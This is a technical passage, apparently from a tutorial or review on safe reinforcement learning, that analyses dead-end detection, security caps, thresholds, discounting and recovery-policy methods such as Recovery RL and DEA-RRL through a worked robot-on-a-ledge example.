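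The size of the gap does not depend on how long the agent spends in dead-ends, because without discounting, extra steps before the terminal failure do not change any of the values.

But the designer can't get a threshold from the theorem alone, because the gap is as wide as the smallest nonzero chance of success anywhere in the process, which depends on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know. Fatemi and colleagues concede that the gap could be extremely narrow. In the gale that cuts the chance of crossing to one in a thousand, the best action has a value of −0.999, so a threshold of −0.99 would wrongly class it as certain death. It is also hard to tell such a small chance from zero using data. A robot that tried to cross a thousand times in the gale would have about a 37% chance of never succeeding, and its records would then look the same as those from a dead-end.

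With infinitely many states there may be no gap. For example, there could be ledges of every length, on which walking has a 0.9 chance of moving the robot one place forward and otherwise puts it on the slope. Walking then has the value $-(1 - 0.9^n)$ at a distance of $n$ steps from the platform. No position is a dead-end, but the values get arbitrarily close to −1, so any threshold above −1 wrongly removes walking at some distance. Fatemi and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to continuous states if integrals replace the sums. That is right for the cap, but the gap theorem needs an extra assumption, such as a known minimum chance of success for every action that is not certain to fail.

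*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* assumes more about the environment and so gets a gap of known size between the values of safe states and dead-ends. The paper gives failure a cost of 1, so its signs are the reverse of those used here, and it discounts later costs by a factor $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. In a safe state, some action always leads to another safe state, so the optimal cost is zero. In a dead-end, failure comes within $H$ steps, so the cost is at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^{H-1}$. A designer who knows $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ and $H$ can put the threshold between zero and this bound, which is about 0.38 for $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.95$ and $H = 20$. The ledge does not meet these assumptions because L is neither safe in this sense nor a dead-end, and a slide has no maximum length.

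A threshold sets how much risk the designer will accept. It removes every action whose chance of failure exceeds a chosen level even with the best later behaviour, including some actions that might have succeeded. In Life-Gate, Fatemi and colleagues found that −0.7 separated most dead-ends from the other states when training was about 90% complete, and they suggested −0.2 as an early warning. They also used the data to choose their thresholds for hospital patients. A threshold nearer zero flags more states and actions. Their paper calls a threshold closer to −0.2 "lower", although the number is higher.

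A fixed threshold can also remove every action in a state. On the ten-position ledge, a threshold of −0.5 removes all three actions at the first position, because even walking has a value of −0.65. Walking is first allowed at the fifth position, where six steps remain and the chance of getting across is 53%. Each step is as risky there as at the start, and the value is higher only because fewer steps remain. A program that uses a threshold therefore needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to keep the action with the highest value. The designer could also compare each action with the best one in the same state and remove those that are worse by more than a set margin. This always leaves at least one action, and it doesn't remove actions because of later risk that the agent can't avoid.

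### Risk over a whole episode

The security condition limits the probability of each action separately, so the total risk in a single step can be large even when a safe action is available. Suppose a state has one safe action and nine risky ones, each of which leads to a dead-end with probability 0.5 and otherwise to safety. The caps are 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for each risky one, which add up to 5.5. The secure random walk gives each risky action a probability of 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09, which is far below its cap. With nine such actions, the agent still enters a dead-end about 41% of the time.

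Repeated choices add to the problem. Suppose the robot stands at the top of the slope and can either stand still, which is perfectly safe, or lean out to look. Leaning out tips it onto the slope with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The value of leaning out is −0.1, because the robot can always stand still afterwards. The caps are therefore 1 and 0.9, and the secure random walk leans out with probability $0.9/1.9$, or about 0.47. Its chance of going onto the slope at each step is

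$$\frac{0.9}{1.9} \times 0.1 \approx 0.047.$$

Over twenty steps, the chance that this happens at least once is $1 - (1-0.047)^{20}$, or about 62%. The policy satisfies the security condition at every step. If the episode has no time limit, the robot is certain to end up on the slope, although a robot that stood still would never fall.

A threshold doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how often the agent takes an action that passes. With $\delta_D = -0.2$, the robot may lean out at every step. If it does, the probability that it has gone onto the slope after twenty steps is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, which is worse than the secure random walk.

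A threshold does give some guarantee for an episode of known length. If the agent starts outside a dead-end and every action it takes has an exact value of at least $\delta_D$, its chance of entering a dead-end or failing is at most $-\delta_D$ at each step. Over $T$ steps, the total chance is therefore at most

$$1 - (1+\delta_D)^T.$$

The designer would need a threshold of about −0.0026 to keep this below 5% for twenty steps. That is feasible where the agent nearly always has a safe action, but on the ledge it would remove every action.

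Some planning methods evaluate the whole run instead. When dead-ends are unavoidable and carry an infinite penalty, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses a second criterion only to break ties. At L, the policy of always walking ranks first, with a 90% chance of success, while no secure policy does better than about 84%. The ranking suits a planner that knows the transition probabilities, but it leaves an exploring agent no freedom to try a more dangerous action.

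An agent that wants some of that freedom can keep an account of the risk it adds. Let $R(s) = -V_D^*(s)$ be the least chance of failure from a state, with $R = 1$ after failure and $R = 0$ at the good ending. After action $a$, the average of $R$ at the next state is $-Q_D^*(s,a)$. The safest action leaves the average where it was, and any other action raises it by

$$c(s,a) = V_D^*(s) - Q_D^*(s,a).$$

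Adding up these increases over $T$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s_T)] = R(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the sum stops if the episode ends early. Since $R$ is 1 after failure and in every dead-end, the left side is at least the chance that the agent has failed or entered a dead-end by then. For the robot at the top of the slope, leaning out has $c = 0.1$. Under the secure random walk, it leans out about 6.2 times on average in twenty steps, counting only the times before it falls, and 6.2 times 0.1 gives the same 62% as before.

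The designer can therefore set an allowance for a whole episode. The agent subtracts $c(s,a)$ from the allowance after each action, and when the remainder is too small for any other action, it takes only the safest one. With exact values, its total chance of failure is at most $R(s_0)$ plus the allowance. With an allowance of 0.3, the robot may lean out three times and must then stand still. Its chance of going onto the slope is 27%, however long the episode lasts.

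## Choosing the discount

The caps, thresholds and risk allowances all rely on a discount of 1, which Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri make a condition of their security theorem. However, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that most work on learned safety estimates uses a discount below 1, because the learning is then better behaved. With a discount below 1, the failure function's values are no longer probabilities of failure, and they always make actions look safer than they are.

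### How discounting makes a distant failure look mild

With a discount $\gamma$, a failure on the first step still counts as −1, but a failure on the $n$th step counts as only $-\gamma^{n-1}$. On the slope, D, every action has the same effect, so

$$V(D) = 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times \gamma V(D), \qquad V(D) = \frac{-0.1}{1 - 0.9\gamma}.$$

The slope's value $V(D)$ is −1 when $\gamma = 1$ but only −0.526 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Jumping from L puts the robot on the slope one step later, so the value of jumping is $\gamma V(D)$, or −0.474 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The cap on the probability of jumping is then 0.526, so the robot can jump more than half the time even though jumping is always fatal. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the cap is still 0.092.

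| Discount | Value of the slope | Cap on jumping | Cap on running | How often the secure random walk jumps | How often it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.36 | never | 27% |
| 0.999 | −0.991 | 0.010 | 0.365 | 0.8% | 28% |
| 0.99 | −0.917 | 0.092 | 0.41 | 6.5% | 34% |
| 0.9 | −0.526 | 0.526 | 0.646 | 25% | 54% |

Discounting breaks the proof of the cap theorem at the step that uses $P_D$, the probability of entering a dead-end. Without discounting, every dead-end has the value −1, so $P_D$ counts in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step onto the slope counts for only 0.474 of its probability, while immediate failure, $F_D$, still counts in full. The cap can therefore rise above $1 - P_D - F_D$, the limit in the security condition. At L this happens for all three actions. For example, running has a limit of 0.4 and a cap of 0.646.

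Discounting can also put actions in the wrong order. If the robot could leap from L with an even chance of landing on the platform or on the ground, leaping would have a value of −0.5 at any discount, because the result is immediate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping has a higher value than leaping even though it is certain to fail, so no threshold can remove the jump and keep the leap.

When failure is certain to come on the $n$th step, counting the action itself as the first, the cap is $1 - \gamma^{n-1}$. It passes one half at the eighth step for $\gamma = 0.9$ and at the seventieth for $\gamma = 0.99$. Keeping it below 5% for a failure on the hundredth step requires a discount of about 0.9995. Discounting affects even short episodes, such as the hospital records that Fatemi and colleagues used, which cover at most 18 four-hour steps (72 hours). With $\gamma = 0.99$, if an action on the first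 step made death on the last step certain, its value would be about −0.84.

If the delay is random, as on the slope, the cap depends on its average length. For a slide that ends with the same probability at every step and lasts $\ell$ steps on average, the cap on entering it is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma/\ell},$$

which is roughly $(1-\gamma)\,\ell$ when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The designer therefore needs some idea of how long dead-ends last before choosing a discount, and that is usually unknown.

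In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) keep the discount below 1 and interpret it as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Under this interpretation, the discounted values of the failure function are exactly the failure probabilities in a world where something lifts the robot to safety with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step that has not ended the episode. In that world the slope is not a dead-end, and 0.526 is the chance that a robot that jumps is rescued before it reaches the ground. This model would be sensible if an operator retrieved robots at random times. Otherwise, the cap gives the robot credit for a rescue that never happens.

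### Why discounting success is safer than discounting failure

Reach-avoid problems, in which an agent must reach a target without entering a forbidden region, have a similar difficulty. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the target is $T$ steps away, the factor $\gamma^T$ makes the value small even if the agent is very likely to reach it safely. The paper corrects for this by dividing the value by a compensation factor that depends only on successful runs.

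In reach-avoid learning, discounting makes the estimate of where the agent can succeed conservative. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that with any discount below 1, the set of states from which the agent appears able to succeed is no larger than the true set, and that it grows towards the true set as the discount approaches 1. This is because discounting reduces the credit for success. In the failure function, it reduces the penalty for failure, so the same approximation underestimates the danger.

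A designer who has to discount could therefore take the caps from the success function $Q_R$ instead. Its discounted value is never more than the greatest chance of success, which is never more than $1 + Q_D^*$, so a policy that stays below the discounted success values is secure whatever the discount. At L with $\gamma = 0.9$, these caps are 0.9 for walking, 0.324 for running and 0 for jumping. They sum to more than one, so a policy can satisfy them.

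These caps become very strict when the goal is far away. At the first position of the ten-position ledge, the cap on walking falls from 0.35 to about 0.14. They are also useless to an agent that has never succeeded if its table starts at zero, because all its caps are then zero. This makes them a poor choice for exploring a long bridge, but they may suit records in which successes are common.

### What a discount of 1 gives up

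One round of the Bellman equation takes a table of values $Q$ and produces a new one, $\mathcal{T}Q$. For any two tables,

$$\max_{s,a} |\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q'(s,a)| \;\leq\; \gamma \max_{s,a} |Q(s,a) - Q'(s,a)|.$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the update is a contraction, so each round multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most $\gamma$. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting values. If $\gamma = 1$, the inequality shows only that the tables do not move further apart. There may then be several solutions, and the starting values can determine which one the program finds.

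A small change to the ledge is enough to cause this. Let the robot also wait at L, which costs nothing and leaves it where it is. Walking is the best of the other actions, with a value of −0.1, so the equation for waiting is

$$Q_D(L,\text{wait}) = \max\{\,Q_D(L,\text{wait}),\; -0.1\,\}.$$

Every number from −0.1 to 0 satisfies the equation. The true value is 0, because a robot that waits forever never falls. If the table starts at 0, the estimate stays there, but if it starts at −1, the estimate rises only to −0.1 as the robot learns the value of walking. More experience doesn't change it, because the target of every further update is the estimate itself. The error also lowers the estimated value of running from −0.6 to −0.64, because running sometimes leaves the robot at L.

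With a discount below 1, the only solution to the equation for waiting is 0. A program that starts at −1 converges to 0, but slowly if the discount is close to 1. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, each update removes at most 1% of the remaining error once waiting has the best value at L.

Castellano and colleagues study a more extreme case, in which transitions are deterministic, the function labels each action safe or unsafe, and an episode can end only in failure. Labelling every state-action pair unsafe then satisfies the Bellman equation, because an unsafe label is consistent as long as all later labels are unsafe too. They prove that every other solution identifies a set of states that the agent cannot enter from outside and can stay in forever without failing. To avoid the useless all-unsafe solution, they give their program some state-action pairs they already know are safe.

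Because the good ending has a fixed value of 0, values of −1 everywhere do not satisfy the failure function's equation if the agent can reach that ending. But the fixed value does not help in a place where the agent can survive only by staying, such as the cave beside the ledge. If the table starts at −1, the cave will keep that value forever and look exactly like a dead-end.

### Episodes that never end

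If the values start at 0, then after $n$ rounds each is the negative of the smallest chance of failing within $n$ steps. They converge to the solution $Q_D^*$, so $1 + Q_D^*$ is the greatest chance of never failing. If the values start at −1, an episode still running after $n$ steps counts as a failure. The values then converge to the solution $Q_R^* - 1$, where $Q_R^*$ is the greatest chance of success. Any other solution between −1 and 0 lies between these two, because a table that is at least as large as another in every entry remains so after each round.

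If the robot waits at L, its greatest chance of never failing is 1, and its greatest chance of success is 0.9. As in the cave, the robot can avoid both success and failure, so we can safely read $1 + Q_D^*$ as the best chance of success only if every episode ends.

Fatemi and colleagues' stated assumption is too weak to guarantee this. They require, as do Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, that from every state at least one trajectory with nonzero probability reaches a terminal state. L with the extra action meets this condition because the robot could walk. But the proof that $-Q_D^*$ is the sum of $P_D$, $F_D$ and $M_D$ assumes that every run under the safest policy ends in death or recovery, and at L the safest policy is to wait forever. The result still holds, since an endless run has a return of 0 and is not a failure. The cap theorem also still holds, but it gives waiting a cap of 1,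 so a robot that never tries to cross counts as perfectly secure.

Life-Gate has an action of this kind. The agent can choose to do nothing. On ordinary squares it drifts one place to the right with probability 0.4 whatever it chooses, but where a wall blocks the drift, it could stay put indefinitely. Fatemi and colleagues start their tables at zero, which is the right choice here. In their appendix they also mention starting at −1, and warn that every action missing from the data would then look like a step into a dead-end. As in the waiting example, a low starting value can also persist for an action the agent has tried thousands of times.

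If every policy is certain to end the episode, the solution is unique even without discounting. After $n$ rounds, two value tables with initial values between −1 and 0 differ by at most the greatest probability, under any policy, that an episode is still running after $n$ steps. This probability is $0.9^n$ on the slope, so learning without a discount converges there as fast as a discount of 0.9 would guarantee. Discounting mainly helps in environments where the agent can loop indefinitely.

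### Practical choices

The simplest option is to keep $\gamma = 1$, start the values at 0 and clip them to the range from −1 to 0. Fatemi and colleagues recommend this clipping for neural networks, which can otherwise produce values that are impossible as probabilities. Clipping prevents an error from growing without limit in a loop, but it doesn't choose between solutions inside the range, such as −0.1 and 0 for waiting. In a small problem, the designer can check for multiple solutions by training two tables on the same experience, one starting from 0 and the other from −1. If the tables converge to the same values, the answer doesn't depend on the starting values. If they still differ after long training, the agent can probably avoid both endings from the states where they differ.

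Some experimental evidence supports learning without a discount. Castellano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, in episodes of up to 200 steps. They compared it with an established safety estimate that used a discount of 0.9999. Their method had fewer failures during training and almost none afterwards. The discounted estimate was fully safe only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

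But the two methods differed in more than the discount. The established one learned from the pendulum's distance to the failure region instead of a safe or unsafe label, and did not use the set of known safe examples. Over 200 steps, a discount of 0.9999 weakens a signal by only about 2%, so the discount probably explains little of the difference in results.

A finite horizon avoids the choice between several solutions. The program learns a separate function for each number of steps, using

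$$Q_D^{(n)}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[\,r_D(s,a,s') + V_D^{(n-1)}(s')\,], \qquad V_D^{(0)} = 0,$$

so that $-Q_D^{(n)}$ is the smallest chance of failing within $n$ steps. Each function depends only on the one before it, and there are no loops. The agent should use the full horizon at every step instead of counting down to the end of the episode. Otherwise jumping on the last step would have the value 0, because the robot could not reach the ground in time.

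With a horizon of 50 steps, the cap on jumping is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.006. A discount of 0.98, under which an episode would continue for 50 steps on average, gives a cap of 0.17. The horizon gives a lower cap because it counts every failure within 50 steps in full. It has to cover the fall but not the whole task, since the security condition concerns only immediate failure and entry into a dead-end. This approach requires fifty functions instead of one, or a network that takes the number of steps as an input. A designer who doesn't know how long a fall can last may also set the horizon too short, which causes the same problem as a low discount.

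If the learning is unstable without a discount, one close to 1 may be the only workable choice, but then the caps need a correction. Assume that failure always comes within $H$ steps of entering a dead-end, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* does to derive its threshold. Entering a dead-end then contributes at least $\gamma^H$ times its probability to the discounted risk. If $Q_{D,\gamma}$ is the exact discounted value, it follows that

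$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \;\leq\; \frac{-Q_{D,\gamma}(s,a)}{\gamma^H},$$

and a policy that stays below $1 + Q_{D,\gamma}(s,a)/\gamma^H$ is secure again. If this number is negative, the cap is 0. A slide on the gravel has no maximum length, but the known factor of 0.474 can take the place of $\gamma^H$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. The corrected caps are then 0.9 for walking, 0.25 for running and 0 for jumping. Running gets less than its undiscounted cap of 0.36 because the correction also enlarges the immediate risk, which discounting had not reduced.

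Without a figure such as $H$, the designer can only guess. Castellano and colleagues remark that there is no straightforward connection between the discount and the threshold needed for safety. Where a connection does exist, it requires similar knowledge. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a function that is negative in the target region, by more than some margin $\epsilon$, and at most $G_{\max}$ elsewhere. If no episode lasts longer than $T_{\max}$ steps, the discounted value of a state from which the policy reaches the target is sure to be negative when

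$$\frac{\gamma^{T_{\max}}}{1-\gamma^{T_{\max}}} > \frac{G_{\max}}{\epsilon}.$$

For episodes of 200 steps and a $G_{\max}$ ten times $\epsilon$, the discount has to be above about 0.9995. Even then, the result only ensures that the value has the correct sign. The sign is enough to decide whether the agent reaches the target, but a security cap also depends on the value's size.

The discount can change during training. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* raises it slowly to 1. For the failure function, this would also solve the problem with waiting, because training with a discount below 1 moves the estimate towards 0 before the discount reaches 1. However, the caps would be too loose for the agent to rely on while the discount is still low. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) instead makes the discount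 a permanent part of what its value function measures, so it does not need to be raised in stages. Its policies tend to reach the target quickly, which is usually desirable, but a permanently discounted failure function would favour actions that postpone failure, even over actions that might prevent it.

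## Whose future behaviour the values assume

The caps and thresholds so far are based on $Q_D^*$, which assumes the safest possible behaviour after the next action. A designer can instead use the same failure signal to train $Q_D^\pi$, which assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy $\pi$.

### Two update rules

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the failure reward $r_D$ and arrives in $s'$. The program moves its estimate for $(s,a)$ a small fraction towards a target. For the two functions, the targets are

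$$\text{optimal:}\quad r_D + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{policy-based:}\quad r_D + \sum_{a'} \pi(s',a')\,Q_D^\pi(s',a'),$$

where the second term is 0 if $s'$ is terminal. The first rule uses the safest next action, and the second averages over the actions the policy would choose.

To compare them, we add a position K before L on the ledge. Walking from K takes the robot to L with probability 0.9 and onto the slope with probability 0.1. Running and jumping work as they do at L, so a robot that runs from K stays at K with probability 0.4.

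If the policy is instead to run every time, its value at L solves $v = -0.6 + 0.4v$, so $v = -1$. Walking from K and then running at L therefore has value $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times (-1) = -1$.

| Position and action | Optimal value | Value if the robot always runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| L, walk | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| L, run | −0.64 | −1 |
| L, jump | −1 | −1 |
| K, walk | −0.19 | −1 |
| K, run | −0.676 | −1 |
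| K, jump | −1 | −1 |

Walking from L has the same value in both columns because no later choice by the robot affects the outcome. At K, the policy-based values are the same as those of a dead-end, although a robot that walked twice would get across 81% of the time.

### What each function is good for

If nobody is going to correct the robot, the right-hand column is accurate, including where it gives a running robot at K no chance. But the designer can't tell from that column whether a better policy could still save the robot.

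Policy-based values still give valid security caps, because they are never higher than the optimal values and so make the caps at least as strict. These caps may be too strict for any policy to satisfy, though. They are 0.9, 0 and 0 at L and all zero at K, so in both states they sum to less than one. Policy-based values also change whenever the policy does, while $Q_D^*$ depends only on the environment.

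Policy-based values can also keep an agent from improving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* gives the example of a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times, decides that such roads are very dangerous and stops practising on them. The beginner could keep practising if an expert were ready to steer the car back.

The optimal values have the opposite weakness. Suppose a program accepts any action with an optimal value of at least −0.7 and otherwise hands control to a safe policy. Running from L has a value of −0.64, so the program accepts it. That value assumes that the robot will walk next if it is still at L. But the robot keeps proposing to run and the program keeps accepting, so the safe policy never takes over and the robot is certain to fail. A threshold of −0.5 would block the run, and the safe policy would then walk across with a 10% chance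 of failure.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built a system with such a handover. A task policy, which learns only from the task reward, proposes an action. A learned failure estimate, the safety critic, gives the action's risk. If the risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead, and its training teaches it to choose actions with the lowest estimated risk. The critic uses the policy-based rule with the sign reversed and a discount. Its target is

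$$c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a')\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Here $\pi$ is the composite policy, meaning the task policy together with the recovery policy's interventions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* instead describes this critic as measuring the task policy alone. The difference matters on the ledge if, for example, the task policy always proposes running, the risk threshold is 0.5 and there is no discount. A critic for the task policy alone gives every action at K a risk of 1, so the recovery policy has no basis for choosing to walk there. A critic for the composite policy may start with the same estimates, but it gives walking from L a risk of 0.1, so the recovery policy walks at L. The estimated risk at L then falls to 0.1, and the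 risk of walking from K falls to 0.19. With enough data on walking, the estimates reach the optimal values.

A different threshold, such as 0.7, can prevent the estimates from settling. While the composite policy walks at L, running has a risk of 0.64, so the system allows it. Once the robot runs there, the estimated risk of running climbs towards 1 and passes 0.7. The recovery policy then takes over, and the estimated risk drops again. The robot therefore alternates between running and walking, which is still better than running until it falls.

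Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a higher $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ let the critic detect danger further from obstacles, but that too high a value made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. This may be partly because the critic averages over the policy's future actions. Given enough time, an error-prone policy will hit a wall from almost any state, so its undiscounted risk is close to 1 almost everywhere. An optimal critic leaves out the risk from avoidable later mistakes because it assumes the best actions from then on.

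They tested the system on six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. In simulation, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. The group found this encouraging because the system could have called a human supervisor at that point. But it also means the warning often came too late or the recovery policy couldn't use it to prevent the violation. When the task was to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than a model-free one.

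### A critic for the recovery policy

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (DEA-RRL) keeps the handover, but its critic assumes that the recovery policy will choose the future actions. The next action in the critic's target comes from the recovery policy, which learns to minimise the critic's estimate. As the recovery policy improves, the estimate approaches the optimal one. Even if the recovery policy stays imperfect, the critic still evaluates the policy that will take over.

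The paper proves that, at the same threshold, an optimal critic allows every policy that a task-policy critic allows. The proof uses only the fact that the optimal risk is never higher than that of any other policy, so the result also holds for Recovery RL's composite policy.

The threshold is based on the paper's lower bound of $\gamma^{H-1}$ for the discounted penalty of a dead-end, where $H$ is the maximum number of steps from a dead-end to failure. The step into the dead-end multiplies this bound by $\gamma$, so the program rejects actions with a discounted penalty of $\gamma^H$ or more.

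The experiments used five tasks built on Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. An episode ended at the first violation. DEA-RRL trained its critic and recovery policy beforehand on a dataset of two million steps, half from an unconstrained learner and half from random actions, and then kept both fixed. The table gives the average reward and violation rate over 500 test episodes, and the number of violations while the task policy was learning.

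| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL | Test violations, Recovery RL | Test violations, DEA-RRL | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0% | 1.8% | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.3% | 9.1% | 1,006 | 786 |
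| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 22% | 4.8% | 546 | 706 |

DEA-RRL earned far more reward in three tasks and about the same in the other two, but it was not always safer. In CarGoal1, a third method, which penalised risk when training the task policy itself, did better than DEA-RRL on both reward (18.7) and test violations (3.5%). It had 6,199 violations while learning.

In a second experiment, each method's critic and recovery policy could override a task policy trained without constraints. In PointGoal1, Recovery RL overrode 55% of steps, and the robot earned a reward of 5.5 with violations in 11.6% of episodes. DEA-RRL overrode 28% of steps, and the robot earned a reward of 10.6 with no violations. This is the paper's best evidence that a policy-based critic blocks actions the robot could have recovered from.

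It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the assumed policy, because the two methods also trained their critics differently. DEA-RRL used a technique that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data. When the researchers trained Recovery RL's critic with a multi-step method, it became much less pessimistic, and they attributed the remaining pessimism to missing actions. If they trained Recovery RL as they describe it, with the task policy alone, their version was probably more pessimistic than the original.

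### Random transitions

The theorem behind DEA-RRL's threshold ignores randomness, and the poster for *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* also limits the claim to deterministic settings. The paper calls a state safe if it is neither a failure nor a dead-end. From any safe state, some action must have a positive probability of leading to another safe state. Without randomness, that probability is 1, so the agent can stay safe forever at a cost of zero.

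With random transitions, a positive probability is not enough. L is a safe state by this definition, but even the best policy from L fails 10% of the time. In Fatemi and colleagues' grid world Life-Gate, an ordinary square with a dead-end on its right has an optimal failure value of −0.4 or lower because the drift is unavoidable.

The threshold then leads the program to accept some actions it should reject and reject some it should accept. Suppose every slide lasts exactly 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the program rejects actions with a cost of at least $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.358. An action that puts the robot on the slope 99% of the time and on the platform 1% of the time has a cost of $0.99 \times 0.358$, or about 0.355, so the program accepts it. An action that reaches the platform 60% of the time and otherwise drops the robot straight to the ground has a cost of 0.4, so the program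 rejects it. If that were the only action in some state, the program would also class the state as a dead-end, because the state's cost would be above the dead-end bound of 0.377.

The proof fails because an action's cost is an average over the possible next states. Unless only one next state is possible, a low average does not guarantee that the next state is safe.

Slides of random length are much less of a problem. The average of $\gamma^n$ over random lengths is never below $\gamma$ raised to the average length, so $H$ can be the longest average time to failure under any policy instead of a strict maximum. The gravel slope takes ten steps on average, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ the lower bound is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, while the actual discounted cost is 0.526. The same argument applies to Life-Gate's dead-ends.

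The paper recommends a small threshold to allow for uncertainty, but one of its comparisons uses 0.7. For the main results, the researchers adjusted the thresholds to make the methods similarly safe, so the experiments don't test the value $\gamma^H$.

### Feasible and catastrophic actions

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) also assumed optimal future behaviour in the labels they used to rank policies. They call an action in a given state feasible if an optimal policy would still have some chance of success afterwards, and catastrophic if it would have none. A state is catastrophic if all its actions are. Their episodes have a fixed length and end in either success or failure, so a non-terminal catastrophic state is a dead-end.

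These labels do not depend on the policy under evaluation, but the bound on its success rate $R(\pi)$ does:

$$R(\pi) \geq 1 - T(\epsilon + c).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the average chance per step that the policy chooses a catastrophic action while success is still possible. The term $c$ is the greatest chance, over all feasible actions, that bad luck leads to a catastrophic state.

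On the ledge, the labels don't distinguish a good policy from a hopeless one. Running from L is feasible because the robot might still be at L afterwards and could then walk. A robot that always runs therefore has $\epsilon = 0$, as does one that always walks, although the runner never succeeds and the walker succeeds 90% of the time. If we count a fall straight to the ground as catastrophic, $c$ is 0.6 because of running, and the bound is negative for both robots whenever $T$ is at least 2. Fatemi and colleagues make the same criticism of the bound for long episodes in dangerous, random environments.

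Counting only the risks that each policy actually takes would fix the bound here and make it exact for both robots. The walking robot takes one step with a risk of 0.1, so its bound is 0.9. The running robot takes a risk of 0.6 each time it is still at L. Weighted by the chance that it is still there, these risks add up to 1 over an unlimited run, so its bound is 0.

In practice, Irpan and colleagues knew that every action in a successful episode was feasible, but not which actions in a failed episode were catastrophic, since the failure might have come from a later mistake or bad luck. One of their scores, SoftOPC, is therefore the average value that a task value function assigns to actions in successful episodes, minus the average it assigns to all recorded actions. They used it to rank 15 robot grasping models with real success rates between 17% and 91%. Its rank correlation with actual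 success was 0.94, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier measure.

The score tracked true performance less closely with added randomness. In a small tree-shaped game with one successful ending, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.51 to 0.39 when a random action replaced the chosen one 40% of the time, and to about 0.2 at higher rates. In the video game Pong, it fell from 0.75 to 0.58 when the game repeated the previous action 25% of the time.

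## Training while the agent explores

Q-learning is off-policy, so an agent can learn $Q_D^*$ without behaving as safely as $Q_D^*$ assumes. The agent can follow the secure random walk and learn both the failure values and the task values from the same steps.

### The algorithm

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give the procedure for values stored in a table. Below, $Q$ is the task function, with its own reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$. The step sizes $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha$ are the fractions of the distance to its target that an estimate moves in each update.

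1. Set $Q_D(s,a)$ and $Q(s,a)$ to 0 for every state and action.
2. In the current state $s$, choose an action by the secure random walk. If every action there has a failure value of −1, choose uniformly at random.
3. Take the action $a$ and observe the task reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Update the failure estimate, with $r_D = -1$ if $s'$ is a failure and 0 otherwise:
$$Q_D(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_D)\,Q_D(s,a) + \alpha_D\,[\,r_D + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a')\,]$$
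5. Update the task estimate from the same step:
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$
6. Continue from $s'$, or start a new episode if $s'$ is terminal, until the task values stop changing.

In steps 4 and 5, the value of a terminal $s'$ is 0.

During training, the agent can also use what it has learned about the task. At each step it follows the secure random walk with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest task value. The designer usually starts with a large $\epsilon$ and lowers it as the task values improve.

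The caps do not apply to these greedy steps. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the agent takes the action with the highest task value at least 80% of the time, even if that action's cap is 0.1. A designer who wants the caps to hold throughout training has to apply them to the combined policy.

### When the task values converge

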